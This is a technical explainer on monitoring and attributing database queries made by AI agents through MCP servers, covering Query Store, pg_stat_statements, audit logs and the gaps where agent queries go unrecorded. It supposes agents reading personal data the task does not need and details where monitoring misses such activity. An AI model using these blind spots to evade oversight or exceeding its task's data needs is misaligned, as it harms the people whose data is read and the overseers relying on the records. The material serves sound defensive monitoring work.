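# Detecting anomalous database queries by AI agents: query history, runtime telemetry and audit logs

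## How an AI agent's query reaches a database and where it is recorded

Organisations keep much of their working data, such as orders, payroll and patient files, in databases. A database is a program that stores data in tables and runs commands, called statements or queries, written in a language named SQL. For example, `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE city = 'Leeds'` returns the names of the customers in Leeds. People and conventional software used to write nearly all queries, but AI agents now write them too. An agent here is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, one of which may run SQL on a production database, the live one that the business depends on.

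Detecting anomalous queries by agents means finding, among all the statements a database has run, those that an agent should not have sent or that nobody expected. The next step is attribution, which means establishing which agent, task and person a statement came from. Much of the evidence is in the database's own records, most of which engineers designed to help diagnose slow queries.

Agents already make a noticeable share of queries in some places. The monitoring company Honeycomb said they account for nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries, in a comment included in the July announcement of a new version of the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which many agents reach their tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Honeycomb was reporting on its own product, so the figure is weak evidence about databases in general.

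### One request, step by step

Take a warehouse manager who types into a chat assistant, "How many orders shipped late last week?" Some seconds later the company's database runs this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders
WHERE shipped_at > promised_at
  AND shipped_at >= '2026-09-28' AND shipped_at < '2026-10-05';
```

The question goes first to the host, an application such as Claude Desktop that runs the conversation and passes text to and from the model. At this point, the manager's identity, the exact wording of the question and any earlier conversation are all in one place, and an investigator might later want them. If the host keeps an agent log (a record, outside the database, of prompts, tool calls and tool results), this information goes into it.

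The model requests a query by producing a tool call, a short structured message containing a tool's name and arguments, because it has no database connection of its own. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the call goes to an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent, such as one for running SQL. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), gives the example of a tool named `execute_sql` whose arguments are a region and the text of a query.

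The manager's question is left out at this step by design. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states the principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation, whose full history stays with the host. This is a sensible privacy rule, since a server that looks up the weather has no need to see a discussion of payroll. But it means an investigator may find that the program that queries the database never received the reason for the query. Besides the SQL, the tool call carries the name and version of the client application, which every request includes in the July 2026 version, according to Model Context Protocol. The request may also carry an access credential that can identify the manager, but neither the credential nor the client details describe the task.

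Depending on the MCP server, either the model or the server writes the SQL. Oracle's server, part of its SQLcl command-line tool, runs what the model sends. Jeff Smith, a product manager at Oracle, says the server does not generate queries from natural language, plan the next step or interpret results. With Microsoft's SQL MCP Server, the model calls a tool such as `read_records` on a table that an administrator has exposed, and the server's query builder composes the statement. Microsoft argues for this design because models make subtle errors in complex SQL and do not give the same output twice. The text in the database's records may therefore be the model's own wording or a template filled in by ordinary code, and odd phrasing is a clue only if the model wrote the SQL. Microsoft's server also caches the results of `read_records`, so it can answer a repeated question without sending the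 database a statement to record.

The MCP server must log in to the database with a credential before it can run anything. The model doesn't need to have that credential. In Oracle's walkthrough of SQLcl, for example, the agent asks for a saved connection by name and the server supplies the stored password. The login is often a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person, and several programs or agents may share it.

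That login determines what the database can record about the manager. Microsoft's *Audit Frontier AI Agents with SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes how this works in its own product. If the MCP server connects with a fixed username and password, the audit log shows that username. If it connects with a managed identity, a credential without a password that Microsoft's cloud issues to a program, the log shows the program. The log shows the manager's name only with on-behalf-of access, where the server exchanges the manager's sign-in token for a database token and connects as the manager. Even then, the log records the statement and who ran it, but not its purpose.

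A successful login opens a session, which is one authenticated connection to a database, from login to disconnection. SQL Server, Microsoft's database, shows each session as a row in a system view. Microsoft's *sys.dm_exec_sessions* lists about fifty columns for this view, including the login name, login time, client program, host machine and number of rows returned so far. No column is designated for an agent's prompt or its reason for a query, though software can store up to 128 bytes of its own data in `context_info`. The client supplies the host name, which can be wrong, and Microsoft warns administrators not to rely on it for security.

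One database session can contain queries from several tasks. With Oracle's local server, a session can come close to matching one task, since the agent in the walkthrough connects, runs its statements and disconnects. Many applications, however, use a connection pool, a set of open sessions that the application reuses for many users or tasks because logging in each time is slow. As Microsoft's *Using Connection Pooling* describes, a program that asks for a connection gets an idle one from the pool if available, and when the program closes the connection, the pool takes it back and leaves it open. The database server registers no logout at that moment, as the consultancy SQLskills points out, and no new login when the connection is next used. In a small demonstration in Microsoft's *Connection Pooling for the SQL Server DBA*, SQL Server still listed sessions that the test program had already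 closed. The manager's count and a colleague's unrelated question ten seconds later can therefore run in the same session, under the same login, with a login time from early that morning.

A single conversation can also be spread across several database sessions. The July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions from the protocol, so any request can go to any running copy of an MCP server. If each copy holds its own database connections, three statements from one conversation may arrive in three different database sessions.

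When the statement runs, the database checks whether the login may read `orders`, works out a plan (the sequence of steps for finding the rows), executes it and returns a single number, 214. The MCP server wraps the number in a tool result, the host passes it to the model, and the model writes a sentence for the manager. At execution, the database has the SQL text, the login, the times and the amount of work done. It doesn't have the model's sentence and can't detect whether the agent later put the result in an email.

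### Four kinds of database record

Execution history is a database's stored record of the statements it has run, kept individually or as totals. People use it to find out why a query has become slower. SQL Server's version is Query Store, which Microsoft's *Tuning workload performance with Query Store* (2015) compares to an airplane's flight data recorder.

A live view is a system view that administrators use to see current sessions and statements, or counters held in memory. One example is the session view in SQL Server. The equivalent in the open-source database PostgreSQL is `pg_stat_activity`, which has a row for each server process with its state and current query.

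An event trace is a stream of records that the database engine writes when chosen events happen inside it. It helps people diagnose a fault by showing what happened and in what order. SQL Server produces these traces with Extended Events. Microsoft's *Extended Events* says the tool lets users collect as much or as little data as they need to monitor, identify or troubleshoot performance.

An audit log is a security record of who did what to which object, written under a set policy. In Azure SQL, Microsoft's cloud database, the log has fields for the login, the statement and, when an application acts on a user's behalf, that application. Administrators can send the log to storage outside the database.

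Of these records, only the audit log was designed to track what people do. Execution history, live views and event traces were developed for performance work and diagnosis. An engineer tuning a slow query wants typical running times over many executions and usually doesn't need to know who sent each one. Microsoft's *Explore Query Store* lists common uses such as fixing slowdowns, finding the queries that use the most resources and checking performance after an upgrade. The listed use closest to detecting an unexpected agent is "identifying and improving unplanned workloads". These three sources can often still help an investigator, since SQL text and timestamps are evidence whatever the reason for collecting them, but gaps in them are to be expected and are not in themselves signs of tampering.

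A single statement can be recorded in several places. Smith (2025), in *Getting Started with our MCP Server for Oracle Database*, directs administrators to the live views `V$SESSION` and `V$SQL`, to Oracle's performance history, and to a table named `DBTOOLS$MCP_LOG`. This table is stored in the database, but the MCP server writes it, so it records tool calls rather than what the engine executed. The sample in Oracle's *Monitoring the SQLcl MCP Server* has four rows for one short session, in which the agent connects to the HR database, runs a `SELECT` on the `employees` table, asks for a description of that table, and disconnects. Each row gives the client application and the model, but not the user's question.

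The database engine's records and the MCP server's log do not always match. In a test of Oracle's server described on the practitioner blog Orabliss (2025), SQLcl ran two queries about language settings on its own as soon as it connected, but the log table, `DBTOOLS$MCP_LOG`, recorded only the connection. An investigator comparing the two would find two statements that no tool call had requested, even though nothing was wrong.

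### Three senses of "anomalous"

People may call a query anomalous because it breaks a rule, because it is statistically unusual (unlike what this login or agent normally sends), or because it is permitted but not needed for the task. Oracle advises administrators to audit the queries that a model runs to detect "anomalies" or attempts to reach restricted data, which suggests that a query can be one without being the other. Because the three categories often overlap, statements that fail one test and pass the others help to distinguish them. The statements used here are invented, like the warehouse manager's.

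Suppose company policy says that agents may read customer data only through a view that hides contact details, but nobody has withdrawn the assistant's access to the underlying table. A clerk asks for a customer's email address and the agent runs:

```sql
SELECT email FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 8841;
```

The task requires this statement, and the agent has sent hundreds like it a day since the spring, but the policy forbids it. A detector that learned what is normal from those months of traffic would not flag it, whereas a simple check of table names against the policy would catch it the first time. If the administrators had enforced the policy through the database's own permissions, the statement would have failed, and monitoring would need to look for the failed attempt.

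Next, the finance director asks for a ten-year comparison that nobody has asked the assistant for before:

```sql
SELECT region, SUM(total) FROM orders
WHERE ordered_at >= '2016-01-01' GROUP BY region;
```

This query reads ten years of orders, while the usual one reads a week, and it may be the heaviest query of the month. It breaks no rule, and it is needed to answer the director's question. Any method that detects rare queries will correctly flag it as unusual, and somebody will then have to find out that it was harmless.

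Finally, go back to the manager who wanted a count of late orders. Suppose that the agent, before answering, also ran:

```sql
SELECT name, phone FROM drivers WHERE driver_id = 57;
```

Dispatchers ask the assistant for drivers' phone numbers all day, so the login has permission to read them and the query is common, but counting late orders doesn't require it. Oracle recommends giving the MCP server's database user only the privileges its work requires. This limits which unneeded queries can run, but it can't prevent them all when one login serves many kinds of question, because the login needs the privileges for every kind and each task uses only some of them.

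Whether a query was needed is generally more a matter of judgement than whether it was forbidden. Smith describes watching a model guess which table held the data it wanted and then sample ten rows to check. Some reviewers would consider that necessary groundwork, while others would object that the model read ten people's records to answer a question about none of them. It is easier to judge whether the driver's phone number was needed, but only for a reviewer who can see the manager's question. That question stays in the host and is not sent to the database, where the SQL text, login and session look the same as when a dispatcher asks.

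## What ordinary agent querying looks like

The warehouse manager's count of late orders needs only one statement, but an agent new to the company's database would seldom start with it. A language model can write good SQL without knowing that this company keeps the promised delivery date in a column named `promised_at`. The usual way to find out is to query the database. A fuller record of the manager's request might look like this (these statements are invented too):

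```sql
-- list the tables
SELECT table_name FROM information_schema.tables;
-- read the column definitions
SELECT column_name, data_type FROM information_schema.columns
WHERE table_name = 'orders';
-- sample a few rows
SELECT * FROM orders LIMIT 5;
-- compute column statistics
SELECT MIN(shipped_at), MAX(shipped_at), COUNT(DISTINCT status) FROM orders;
-- try part of the query (fails: no column has this name)
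SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE shipped_at > promised_date;
-- correct the error
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE shipped_at > promised_at;
-- run the whole query
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE shipped_at > promised_at
AND shipped_at >= '2026-09-28' AND shipped_at < '2026-10-05';
```

The agent uses most of these statements to explore the database. It reads the schema, which is the database's description of its tables and columns, and then looks at real values to see how the company writes dates and status codes. Only the last statement answers the manager's question.

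Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026), in *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, describe nearly the same sequence. They built a simple agent for Spark SQL, an engine for querying very large datasets. For the question "How many superheroes have blue eyes?", the agent runs `SHOW TABLES`, fetches the definitions of two tables, drafts a query, has a language model check its syntax, and runs the query. The syntax check took the largest share of the time with every model they tested, but it happens outside the database, so the database's records would show only a pause before the final query.

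Schema reading can also be missing from the database logs. Biswal, Lei and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentSM* that companies often store schema information in files, which an agent can read without querying the database.

*Claudeception*, a small test by the cloud database company MotherDuck, shows how an agent corrects errors, unlike the study by Eizaguirre and colleagues, which stopped its agent after the first full query. MotherDuck gave Claude Opus 4.5 fifty questions from BIRD, a benchmark for text-to-SQL (turning a question in ordinary language into SQL), and had other Claude models sort the results. The agent answered 23 questions in a single attempt, worked through 25 in several rounds and struggled with two. In one successful run, its first query returned no rows, so it reconsidered the question and wrote another. A database would record that first query as a success because it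 ran without error, so counting failed statements misses some of an agent's mistakes.

Other failures never reach the database. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2026) logged 8,199 runs of the agent in an open-source SQL client, mostly with small models on local hardware. The client's own tool server refused 14,008 tool calls, for instance because a required field was missing. The count is weak evidence about larger commercial models, but it shows that an agent can fail repeatedly without the failures appearing in the database's records.

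Models also repeat their mistakes. Bozoğlan and colleagues cite work by Gumaan in which the probability of a model repeating a failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54 once the failure was in its transcript. Those models were tiny, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Still, when an agent sends the same invalid statement several times in a row, it may only be because its model is weak.

### How many queries one question takes

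The most detailed count comes from *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model 22 tasks that each required data from two separate databases, such as customer records in one and the customers' upvotes in another. The model attempted each task twice, and about half of the 44 resulting traces ended in a correct result. The researchers labelled every action by hand, then repeated the experiment with hints in the prompt, such as which column held the relevant information.

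| Activity | Mean per trace, no hints | Mean per trace, with hints | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking through tables and sample rows | 3.44 | 2.95 | −14.2% |
| Checking column values and statistics | 3.56 | 2.57 | −27.7% |
| Partial attempts at the answer | 4.28 | 2.71 | −36.6% |
| Full attempts at the answer | 1.26 | 1.05 | −16.6% |
| Total | 12.67 | 10.38 | −18.1% |

Without hints, more than half of the queries were exploration and about one in ten was an attempt at the whole problem. The breakdown is approximate, since the four activities add up to 12.54 queries rather than the total of 12.67, and with hints they fall more than one query short of the total. Agents tended to explore tables first, then check column statistics, then attempt the answer, but they did all three throughout the traces, so a schema query is not suspicious just because it comes late in a session.

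The effect of the hints matters to anyone who compares new activity against a baseline of normal activity. A developer who adds two sentences about column names to an agent's prompt could cut the number of queries it runs by a fifth and change their mix. The agent's users, permissions and tasks would stay the same, and nothing in the database would explain the shift.

Measurements from 2026 of how much agents do per task differ, partly because researchers count different things. *DataWeave* (2026) reports means of 8.8 and 9.0 tool calls per question for two versions of a data-analysis agent, with a median of eight. In *SQLAgent*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that an older agent they used for comparison made three database calls and eleven language model calls per question. Biswal and colleagues measured an average of 18.1 steps for a standard coding agent on a harder benchmark,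 but a step there can be reading a file or running Python. An administrator can't rely on the literature for a normal number of queries per question and would have to measure it for each agent.

Those figures all come from test questions. Production data is scarcer, and the most direct comparison is MotherDuck's *Agents Don't Query Like Humans Do*, which uses the company's query history. MotherDuck counted queries typed into its web interface as human and queries sent through its MCP server as agent queries. Agents ran 29 times as many queries as people did in the latest month, up from 16 and 6 times in the two months before. The median gap between queries was 4 seconds for agents and 60 seconds for people. The median agent query scanned 7,000 rows, compared with 200,000 for people, and many agent queries only read table schemas.

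MotherDuck has a commercial interest in these numbers, because it promotes its database as suited to agents, and it gives no sample size. MotherDuck also excludes from its human group anyone who queries through a script or another program. Its ratio would put agents at about 97% of the two groups combined, whereas Honeycomb's figure for its own product was nearly 20%, so the share evidently depends heavily on the product and on what its owner counts. The short gaps are easier to believe because they agree with the laboratory results. The median question in *DataWeave* took about eight tool calls and 18 seconds, or roughly one call every two seconds.

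Long idle periods also seem to be normal. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analysed a day of production traces from a coding agent, a search agent and a general assistant, and found that sessions spent far more time idle than working. None of these was a database agent, but one that waits for a person to read its answer and type the next question would presumably show the same bursts and pauses.

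### The same exploration, with different SQL

Agents that keep no memory between tasks have to explore the same database anew for each one. Biswal and colleagues looked at the first seven steps an agent took on many questions about one database. The agent consistently began by reading the schema and any accompanying notes, but its later choices varied more. For example, it used a search tool to find relevant tables for only 30% of the questions. In a sample of 75 questions across several databases, a standard coding agent spent most of its steps analysing schemas.

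AgentSM, built by Biswal and colleagues, reduces this repetition by storing earlier exploration for reuse. A language model invents questions about each database, and an agent works through them before any user has asked anything. Jiang and colleagues do something similar with software that builds queries piece by piece, runs them on the live database, keeps the ones that return useful rows and downgrades the paths that led to errors or empty results. One of their examples selects every column for all male users over the age of 20. An investigator who found that query in an audit log would see a request for personal data that no user's question had prompted, even though the software was working as intended.

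Separate attempts at one question also overlap heavily. Liu and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, make 50 independent attempts at each question in BIRD, then broke the resulting query plans into sub-plans, such as scanning one table or joining two. Distinct sub-plans often made up less than 10–20% of the total. Biswal and colleagues mistakenly cite this as a finding about whole trajectories, meaning everything an agent does on a task. Two statements can share nearly all their sub-plans and still differ as text, so monitoring that searches for identical SQL would miss most of the repetition.

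An agent given the same task twice may issue different statements. Biswal and colleagues report that even setting a model's temperature, which controls randomness in its output, to zero does not guarantee the same behaviour. A trivial syntax error partway through can make an agent abandon a correct approach and try another. So if an investigator replays a prompt and gets different SQL, that is only weak evidence that the original statement came from somewhere else.

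The pattern also depends on the model. Eizaguirre and colleagues found that some models repeated or skipped tools in the usual sequence. On eight fairly easy questions, the average time to an answer ranged from 6.55 seconds with GPT-4o to 79.63 seconds with GLM-5. Network and provider delays probably explain part of that range, since the slowest models also had the most variable times. But an organisation that switches models should still expect its agent's traffic to change, even if its users and their questions stay the same.

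### Why this resembles reconnaissance

Neither a newly connected agent nor an intruder with a stolen database password knows the table names, but both can find them by querying the database. For the intruder, this is part of reconnaissance, the stage of an attack spent learning what a system contains. Several signs that security staff look for in human accounts are therefore much less useful when the account belongs to an agent.

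Schema reading is the clearest example of behavior that is ordinary for an agent but can be suspicious for a human user. An agent may list every table in the database at the start of every conversation. A payroll clerk works through the screens of an application and has no reason to do this, so a listing under the clerk's login is worth investigating.

A burst of queries from a human account is suspicious because people need time to read one result before typing the next query. Ten queries in twenty seconds from such an account suggest a script, possibly one copying data, but *DataWeave* measured about the same pace for an agent.

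Agents guess at table and column names, as a stranger to the database would, so failed statements alone don't distinguish the two. The error from the invented `promised_date` column above is a typical example. The reason for the failure may help. A nonexistent column points to a wrong guess, while a permission error means the agent tried to reach something its login isn't allowed to read. But an agent that lists all the tables and samples the likely ones may run into a restricted table by accident.

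Conventional software sends the same SQL statements for years and changes only the values in them, so a new statement is a good warning sign. Databases can group statements by fingerprint, which is a statement's form without its literal values. A new fingerprint from an old application usually means that a developer has released a new version or that somebody is misusing the application's login. An agent that writes its own SQL regularly produces new fingerprints during ordinary work, so they are a weaker warning sign.

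How new an agent's queries are depends on how much detail the comparison keeps. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) generated more than 20,000 questions with matching SQL for 376 database schemas and found that a few hundred templates covered the vast majority of the queries. Since so few templates fit so many schemas, they almost certainly leave out table and column names. A fingerprint keeps those names, so an agent's statement can have a new fingerprint but an ordinary shape. However, the queries were generated for the study, and real users may ask more unusual questions. Where ordinary code composes the SQL, as in Microsoft's server, a new shape should still be rare enough to investigate.

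The problem is worse when an agent shares a service account. If an agent starts using the login of an old order-processing program, its exploratory queries appear under a login previously used for only a few dozen kinds of statement. Either the alerts for that login fire constantly or somebody turns them off, and an intruder who steals the login is then harder to notice than before.

### What might still stand out

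Exploration explains why an agent reads the schema of a table it never uses, but less easily explains why it would read many of that table's rows. A monitor could therefore compare the tables whose rows an agent has read with the tables its task needs. A question about late orders might reasonably involve `orders` and `shipments`, but not `salaries`. The comparison would sometimes raise false alarms, because agents sample tables on a guess, as Smith saw with Oracle's server. Somebody would also have to know the task and decide in advance which tables it needs.

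The number of rows returned is another candidate signal. Sampling returns a few rows and a count returns one, so a statement that returns 50,000 customer records is unlikely to be exploration, although a user may have asked for an export. MotherDuck instead measured rows scanned, which can be far higher. Counting a year's orders, for example, may scan 200,000 rows and return a single number. A limit on each statement would miss an agent that fetches 50 rows at a time all afternoon, but a running total would catch it. *FactGate* (2026) describes a gateway that restricts an agent to the data for its task and keeps a running total of how much data the agent has been exposed to.

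Writes during a read task are easier to recognise, since answering a question about late orders should not require an `INSERT`, `UPDATE` or `DELETE` on business tables. Supporting software may still write to other tables on its own, as Oracle's MCP server does to its log table. The rule may become harder to apply if agents start trying out changes and then undoing them, as Liu and colleagues expect, for instance when looking for a replacement crew for a delayed flight. If the login is read-only, an attempted write fails, and that failure is a stronger sign of unusual behaviour than an error caused by a misspelled column name.

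There is little evidence that any of these features would expose a misbehaving agent. Liu et al., Biswal et al. and Eizaguirre et al. all recorded agents working on harmless benchmark questions, with no misuse for comparison. MotherDuck measured volume, pace and rows scanned on production traffic, but it compared agents with people. Those differences could help identify an agent on a shared login, but they can't show whether the agent is misbehaving. MotherDuck also gives medians without showing how much the two groups overlap, and a detection rule would depend on that overlap.

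One experiment with *FactGate* suggests that strict rules can reject ordinary queries. Claude wrote SQL for 40 reporting questions without information on which forms of SQL the gateway accepts. The gateway could process 28 of the statements unedited and rejected the other 12, which contained common features such as a left join or a function that formats values as text. The experiment measured how much ordinary SQL the gateway can handle, not how well it detects misuse, but a security team that treated every rejection as an alarm would have had 12 false alarms.

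## Execution history: what the database remembers about past queries

Some of the signals that might expose a misbehaving agent, such as a running total of the rows it has read, require a record of past queries. Databases store this execution history in one of two ways. An aggregating store groups similar statements and keeps totals for each group, as SQL Server's Query Store and PostgreSQL's `pg_stat_statements` do. A per-statement history keeps one row for each execution, as in Databricks's `system.query.history` table, Snowflake's `QUERY_HISTORY` and the `INFORMATION_SCHEMA.JOBS` view in Google's BigQuery.

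The split probably reflects the work each kind of database does. An order-processing database may run the same short lookup hundreds of times a second, so storing a row for every execution would add a lot of overhead, and an engineer tuning the lookup can usually work from an average. A data warehouse typically runs fewer and larger queries, so storing a row for each one adds relatively little overhead.

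An aggregating store needs a rule for which statements count as the same, and fingerprints supply it. Take these two lookups:

```sql
SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 8841;
SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 8842;
```

Without their literal values, both become `SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE customer_id = ?`. The database turns this form into a short number, called a hash, and uses it to match later statements to the group. Products differ in how strictly they group statements, and this difference matters a good deal for agents.

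### Query Store, step by step

Query Store isn't always running. According to Microsoft's *Manage the Query Store*, it is on by default in databases created in SQL Server 2022, and administrators can't turn it off in Azure SQL Database. A database from an older version may never have had it on, and turning it on after an incident doesn't recover earlier queries.

Microsoft's *How Query Store collects data* explains that SQL Server sends a statement's text and first plan to Query Store when it compiles the statement, which means working out its plan. If a later compilation produces a different plan, SQL Server adds that one too. When a client sends several statements together as a batch, each gets its own text entry. Query Store keeps comments inside a statement but drops any before or after it, so if an application labels its queries with a comment at the front, Query Store won't record the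 label.

Query Store captures a query only when it compiles, so some failures probably don't appear there. When the agent in the earlier example guessed at a column named `promised_date`, SQL Server would have had no valid plan to store. This makes Query Store a poor source for counting an agent's wrong guesses.

Query Store also leaves out many statements that compile and run successfully, depending on the capture mode the administrator chooses. `ALL` captures every query, while `NONE` captures no new queries but continues to count those already in the store. `AUTO` skips queries that run infrequently and use little processor time, and `CUSTOM` lets the administrator set the thresholds. Under `AUTO`, a query must run 30 times, use one second of processor time in compilation, or use a tenth of a second of processor time in execution within a day (Lyth, 2025, *Optimizing Query Store Memory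 Usage for Ad hoc Workloads*). Until it meets one of these conditions, Query Store holds only its hash and some running counts in memory. If the day ends first, Query Store discards them, and the next execution restarts the count.

The agent's unneeded lookup of a driver's phone number, in the earlier example, finds one row by its id, runs once, and would take far less than a tenth of a second, so Query Store would not capture it under `AUTO`. Query Store does capture statements inside stored procedures (SQL programs saved in the database) in every mode except `NONE`, but an agent that writes its own SQL doesn't use them much. Microsoft recommends `ALL` to people who want to identify new queries in their workload, which is roughly what anyone monitoring an agent wants to do.

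Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about the default capture mode. *Manage the Query Store* gives `AUTO` for SQL Server 2019 and later, whereas *sys.database_query_store_options (Transact-SQL)* gives `ALL` for SQL Server 2016 and later. The `query_capture_mode` column of the `sys.database_query_store_options` view shows which mode a particular database uses.

Query Store groups captured queries by a key that includes the statement's text, the stored procedure it belongs to, and the connection settings that affect its plan. The same text can therefore have several entries, for example if two programs connect with different settings. This occasionally helps an investigator separate an agent from other users of the same login, but only by chance.

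Because the key includes the text, Query Store groups queries more strictly than a fingerprint would. The two customer lookups above count as two queries unless something replaces the customer number with a parameter, a placeholder whose value the client sends separately. In Lyth's test, a script ran 100,000 statements an hour that differed only in one number, and the memory that Query Store used for their hashes rose from 131 MB in the first hour to 803 MB in the sixth. Shortening the evaluation period from a day to an hour kept memory below 280 MB. However, an agent's queries could then more easily go unrecorded, because a query that uses few resources would have to run 30 times within one hour to qualify.

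An investigator who wants looser grouping can use the `query_hash` column, which Microsoft's *sys.query_store_query (Transact-SQL)* describes as a hash of the query's shape. It groups statements that differ only in their literal values, provided Query Store captured them. The same view gives the time when SQL Server first compiled each query, which helps find statements that appeared on the day somebody connected an agent. However, a query that cleanup deleted will look new if it runs again.

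Clients can parameterise their own queries, and SQL Server automatically parameterises some very simple statements. Administrators can also turn on forced parameterization, which replaces the literals in incoming queries with parameters. Brent Ozar Unlimited's *There Are Days When I Feel Like Giving Up on the Plan* (2026), a post from a SQL Server consultancy, explains that this setting is appealing because many newer automatic tuning features work only if they can follow the same query over time. The setting makes an agent's repeated lookups easier to count, but the stored text no longer shows which customer each lookup was for.

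SQL Server replaces an ordinary view with its underlying tables before it produces a plan. If agents may read customer data only through a view, as in the earlier example policy, a query that follows the rule still has a plan that names the `customers` table. A check for violations should therefore search the stored query text instead. The text is unlikely to be too long to store, because Microsoft's *sys.query_store_query_text (Transact-SQL)* lists a column type that can hold about two gigabytes.

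When a statement finishes, the engine adds the statement's measurements to a row for the current interval. Intervals last an hour by default, but administrators can choose another length from a fixed list ranging from one minute to one day. Each row covers one plan, one interval and one type of outcome (a normal finish, a cancellation by the client, or an error). Microsoft's *sys.query_store_runtime_stats (Transact-SQL)* says that each row contains the number of executions, when the first and last ended, and the average, latest, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of measurements such as duration, processor time and rows returned.

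Neither this view nor the one that lists queries has a column for the login, session, host or client program, so Query Store can show that a statement ran and roughly when, but not who ran it. It keeps a reference to the batch in which SQL Server last compiled the query. While that batch remains in the server's memory, an investigator can retrieve its full text and see which other statements it contained.

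Query Store's rows for errors contain no error message, so if an agent's query stops during execution, its row looks the same whether the cause was a division by zero or something more worrying. Cancelled queries have their own row type, but Query Store records no statistics for a query if the client program crashes or somebody terminates the session.

Query Store holds new statistics in memory and writes them to disk every 15 minutes by default. Investigators don't have to wait for the write, because the views combine data from memory and disk, but a crash can destroy whatever hasn't been written yet. Mattcc (2024) tested this on Azure SQL Database in *Demonstrating Scenarios Where Query Store Does Not Capture Runtime Statistics for Unfinished*, a post on a Microsoft support blog. A finished `SELECT` appeared in Query Store, but its statistics disappeared when Mattcc moved the database to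 a larger service tier before the next write to disk. The statistics survived when Mattcc forced the write before changing tiers. An `INSERT` that was still running when the tier changed left no statistics.

The `SELECT` in that test ran inside a transaction (a group of changes that succeed or fail together). The database then rolled back the transaction, but Query Store kept the query's statistics. So an agent's `UPDATE` in Query Store is evidence that the statement ran, but the database may have rolled back the change.

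By default, Query Store keeps data for 30 days and has a size limit of 1,000 MB. When it reaches 90% of that limit, a cleanup process deletes the oldest queries and those that used the fewest resources first, stopping at about 80%. Query Store is therefore unlikely to capture lightweight lookups of individual records, and those it does capture are among the first it deletes. If cleanup falls behind, Query Store becomes read-only and stops collecting data until there is room.

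It also becomes read-only when the number of different statements reaches an internal memory limit. An agent that writes new SQL for every question makes this more likely, and its later queries would then not be recorded. The `readonly_reason` column shows the cause while the read-only state lasts.

Administrators may also delete evidence during routine maintenance. Microsoft provides a script that removes ad hoc queries (those a client sent directly rather than through a stored procedure) that haven't run in the past five minutes, to save space for "queries we really need to track". That is reasonable for tuning, but where an agent writes its own SQL, the script would remove most of the record of what the agent had done.

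Finally, some organisations connect agents to a read replica, a copy of the database that accepts no changes, so that heavy queries don't slow the main one. This is sensible, but the execution history may then omit the agents' queries. Microsoft's *Query Store for secondary replicas* lists SQL Server 2025 as the first version that records queries run on a replica, although an administrator can enable this in SQL Server 2022 with a special setting. Without that setting, an agent that reads only from the replica doesn't appear in the 2022 version's history.

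### PostgreSQL's running totals

PostgreSQL's simpler version, `pg_stat_statements`, is an optional module that needs space in the server's shared memory. Adding it requires a restart, according to the PostgreSQL documentation page *pg_stat_statements*. An investigator who finds it missing would have to interrupt the production database to install it, and it would then record only later queries.

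Once loaded, the module computes a query ID from the structure of each statement and replaces literal values in the stored text with placeholders such as `$1`. When a statement finishes, the module updates the totals for its ID, including calls and rows. Failed statements add nothing. The query ID is closer to a true fingerprint than Query Store's key, because statements that differ only in their literal values share a row. A program that sends the customer number as a parameter rather than a literal gets a separate row, even if the stored text looks the same.

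PostgreSQL keeps a separate row for each combination of database, user and query ID. Including the user is an advantage over Query Store. If an agent has its own login, an investigator can list everything it has run that is still in the view, even if other programs send identical statements. A shared service account removes this advantage because the agent's calls and the other programs' calls are counted together.

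The module's main weakness is that it doesn't show when calls happened. It keeps only running totals since the last reset, so 1.8 million calls in a row could have taken a year or an afternoon. Monitoring tools solve this by copying the view every few minutes and subtracting each copy from the next. If nobody set that up before the incident, the investigator has only the totals.

The module also limits how many distinct statements it tracks, to 5,000 by default. When it needs room, it discards those with the fewest executions. An agent exploring a database produces many statements that run only once or twice, so these are likely to be discarded early. A busy agent can also push out other users' rare statements, including an intruder's.

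Upgrading the database software can change query fingerprints. *PostgreSQL 19*, from a Postgres Pro series on the new version, lists changes to how the module normalises `FETCH` commands and lists of parameters inside `IN (...)`. Statements that used to occupy several rows may share one after an upgrade. A detector that compares fingerprints from before and after the upgrade could then wrongly report a change in the agent's behaviour.

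### 50,000 customer records, one id at a time

Suppose that an agent with a tool for running code writes a short program to read customer records. The program loops through 50,000 ids and sends the same statement for each, with the id as a parameter:

```sql
SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE customer_id = @id;
```

It starts at 10:05 and finishes just before 10:45. An investigator who joins Query Store's views would find a single row of statistics for all this. Leaving out timings and similar measurements, it looks like this (the example is invented, but the columns are real):

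| Column | Value |
|---|---|
| `query_sql_text` | `SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE customer_id = @id` |
| `execution_type_desc` | Regular |
| `count_executions` | 50,000 |
| `first_execution_time` | 10:05:00 |
| `last_execution_time` | 10:44:59 |
| `avg_rowcount` | 1 |
| `min_rowcount` | 1 |
| `max_rowcount` | 1 |

Multiplying the number of executions by the average number of rows gives a total of 50,000 rows, although no execution returned more than one. The lookups averaged about 21 a second, too fast for a person typing. Every id also existed. If the program had been guessing, some lookups would have found nothing, so the minimum row count would be 0 and the average less than 1.

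The row doesn't contain the ids, so the company couldn't use it to work out which customers to notify. It also doesn't record the order of the lookups or whether they came from one session or forty. A steady 21 lookups a second would produce the same figures as two short bursts separated by a long pause. One-minute intervals would reveal the bursts but would add many more rows to a store with a size limit.

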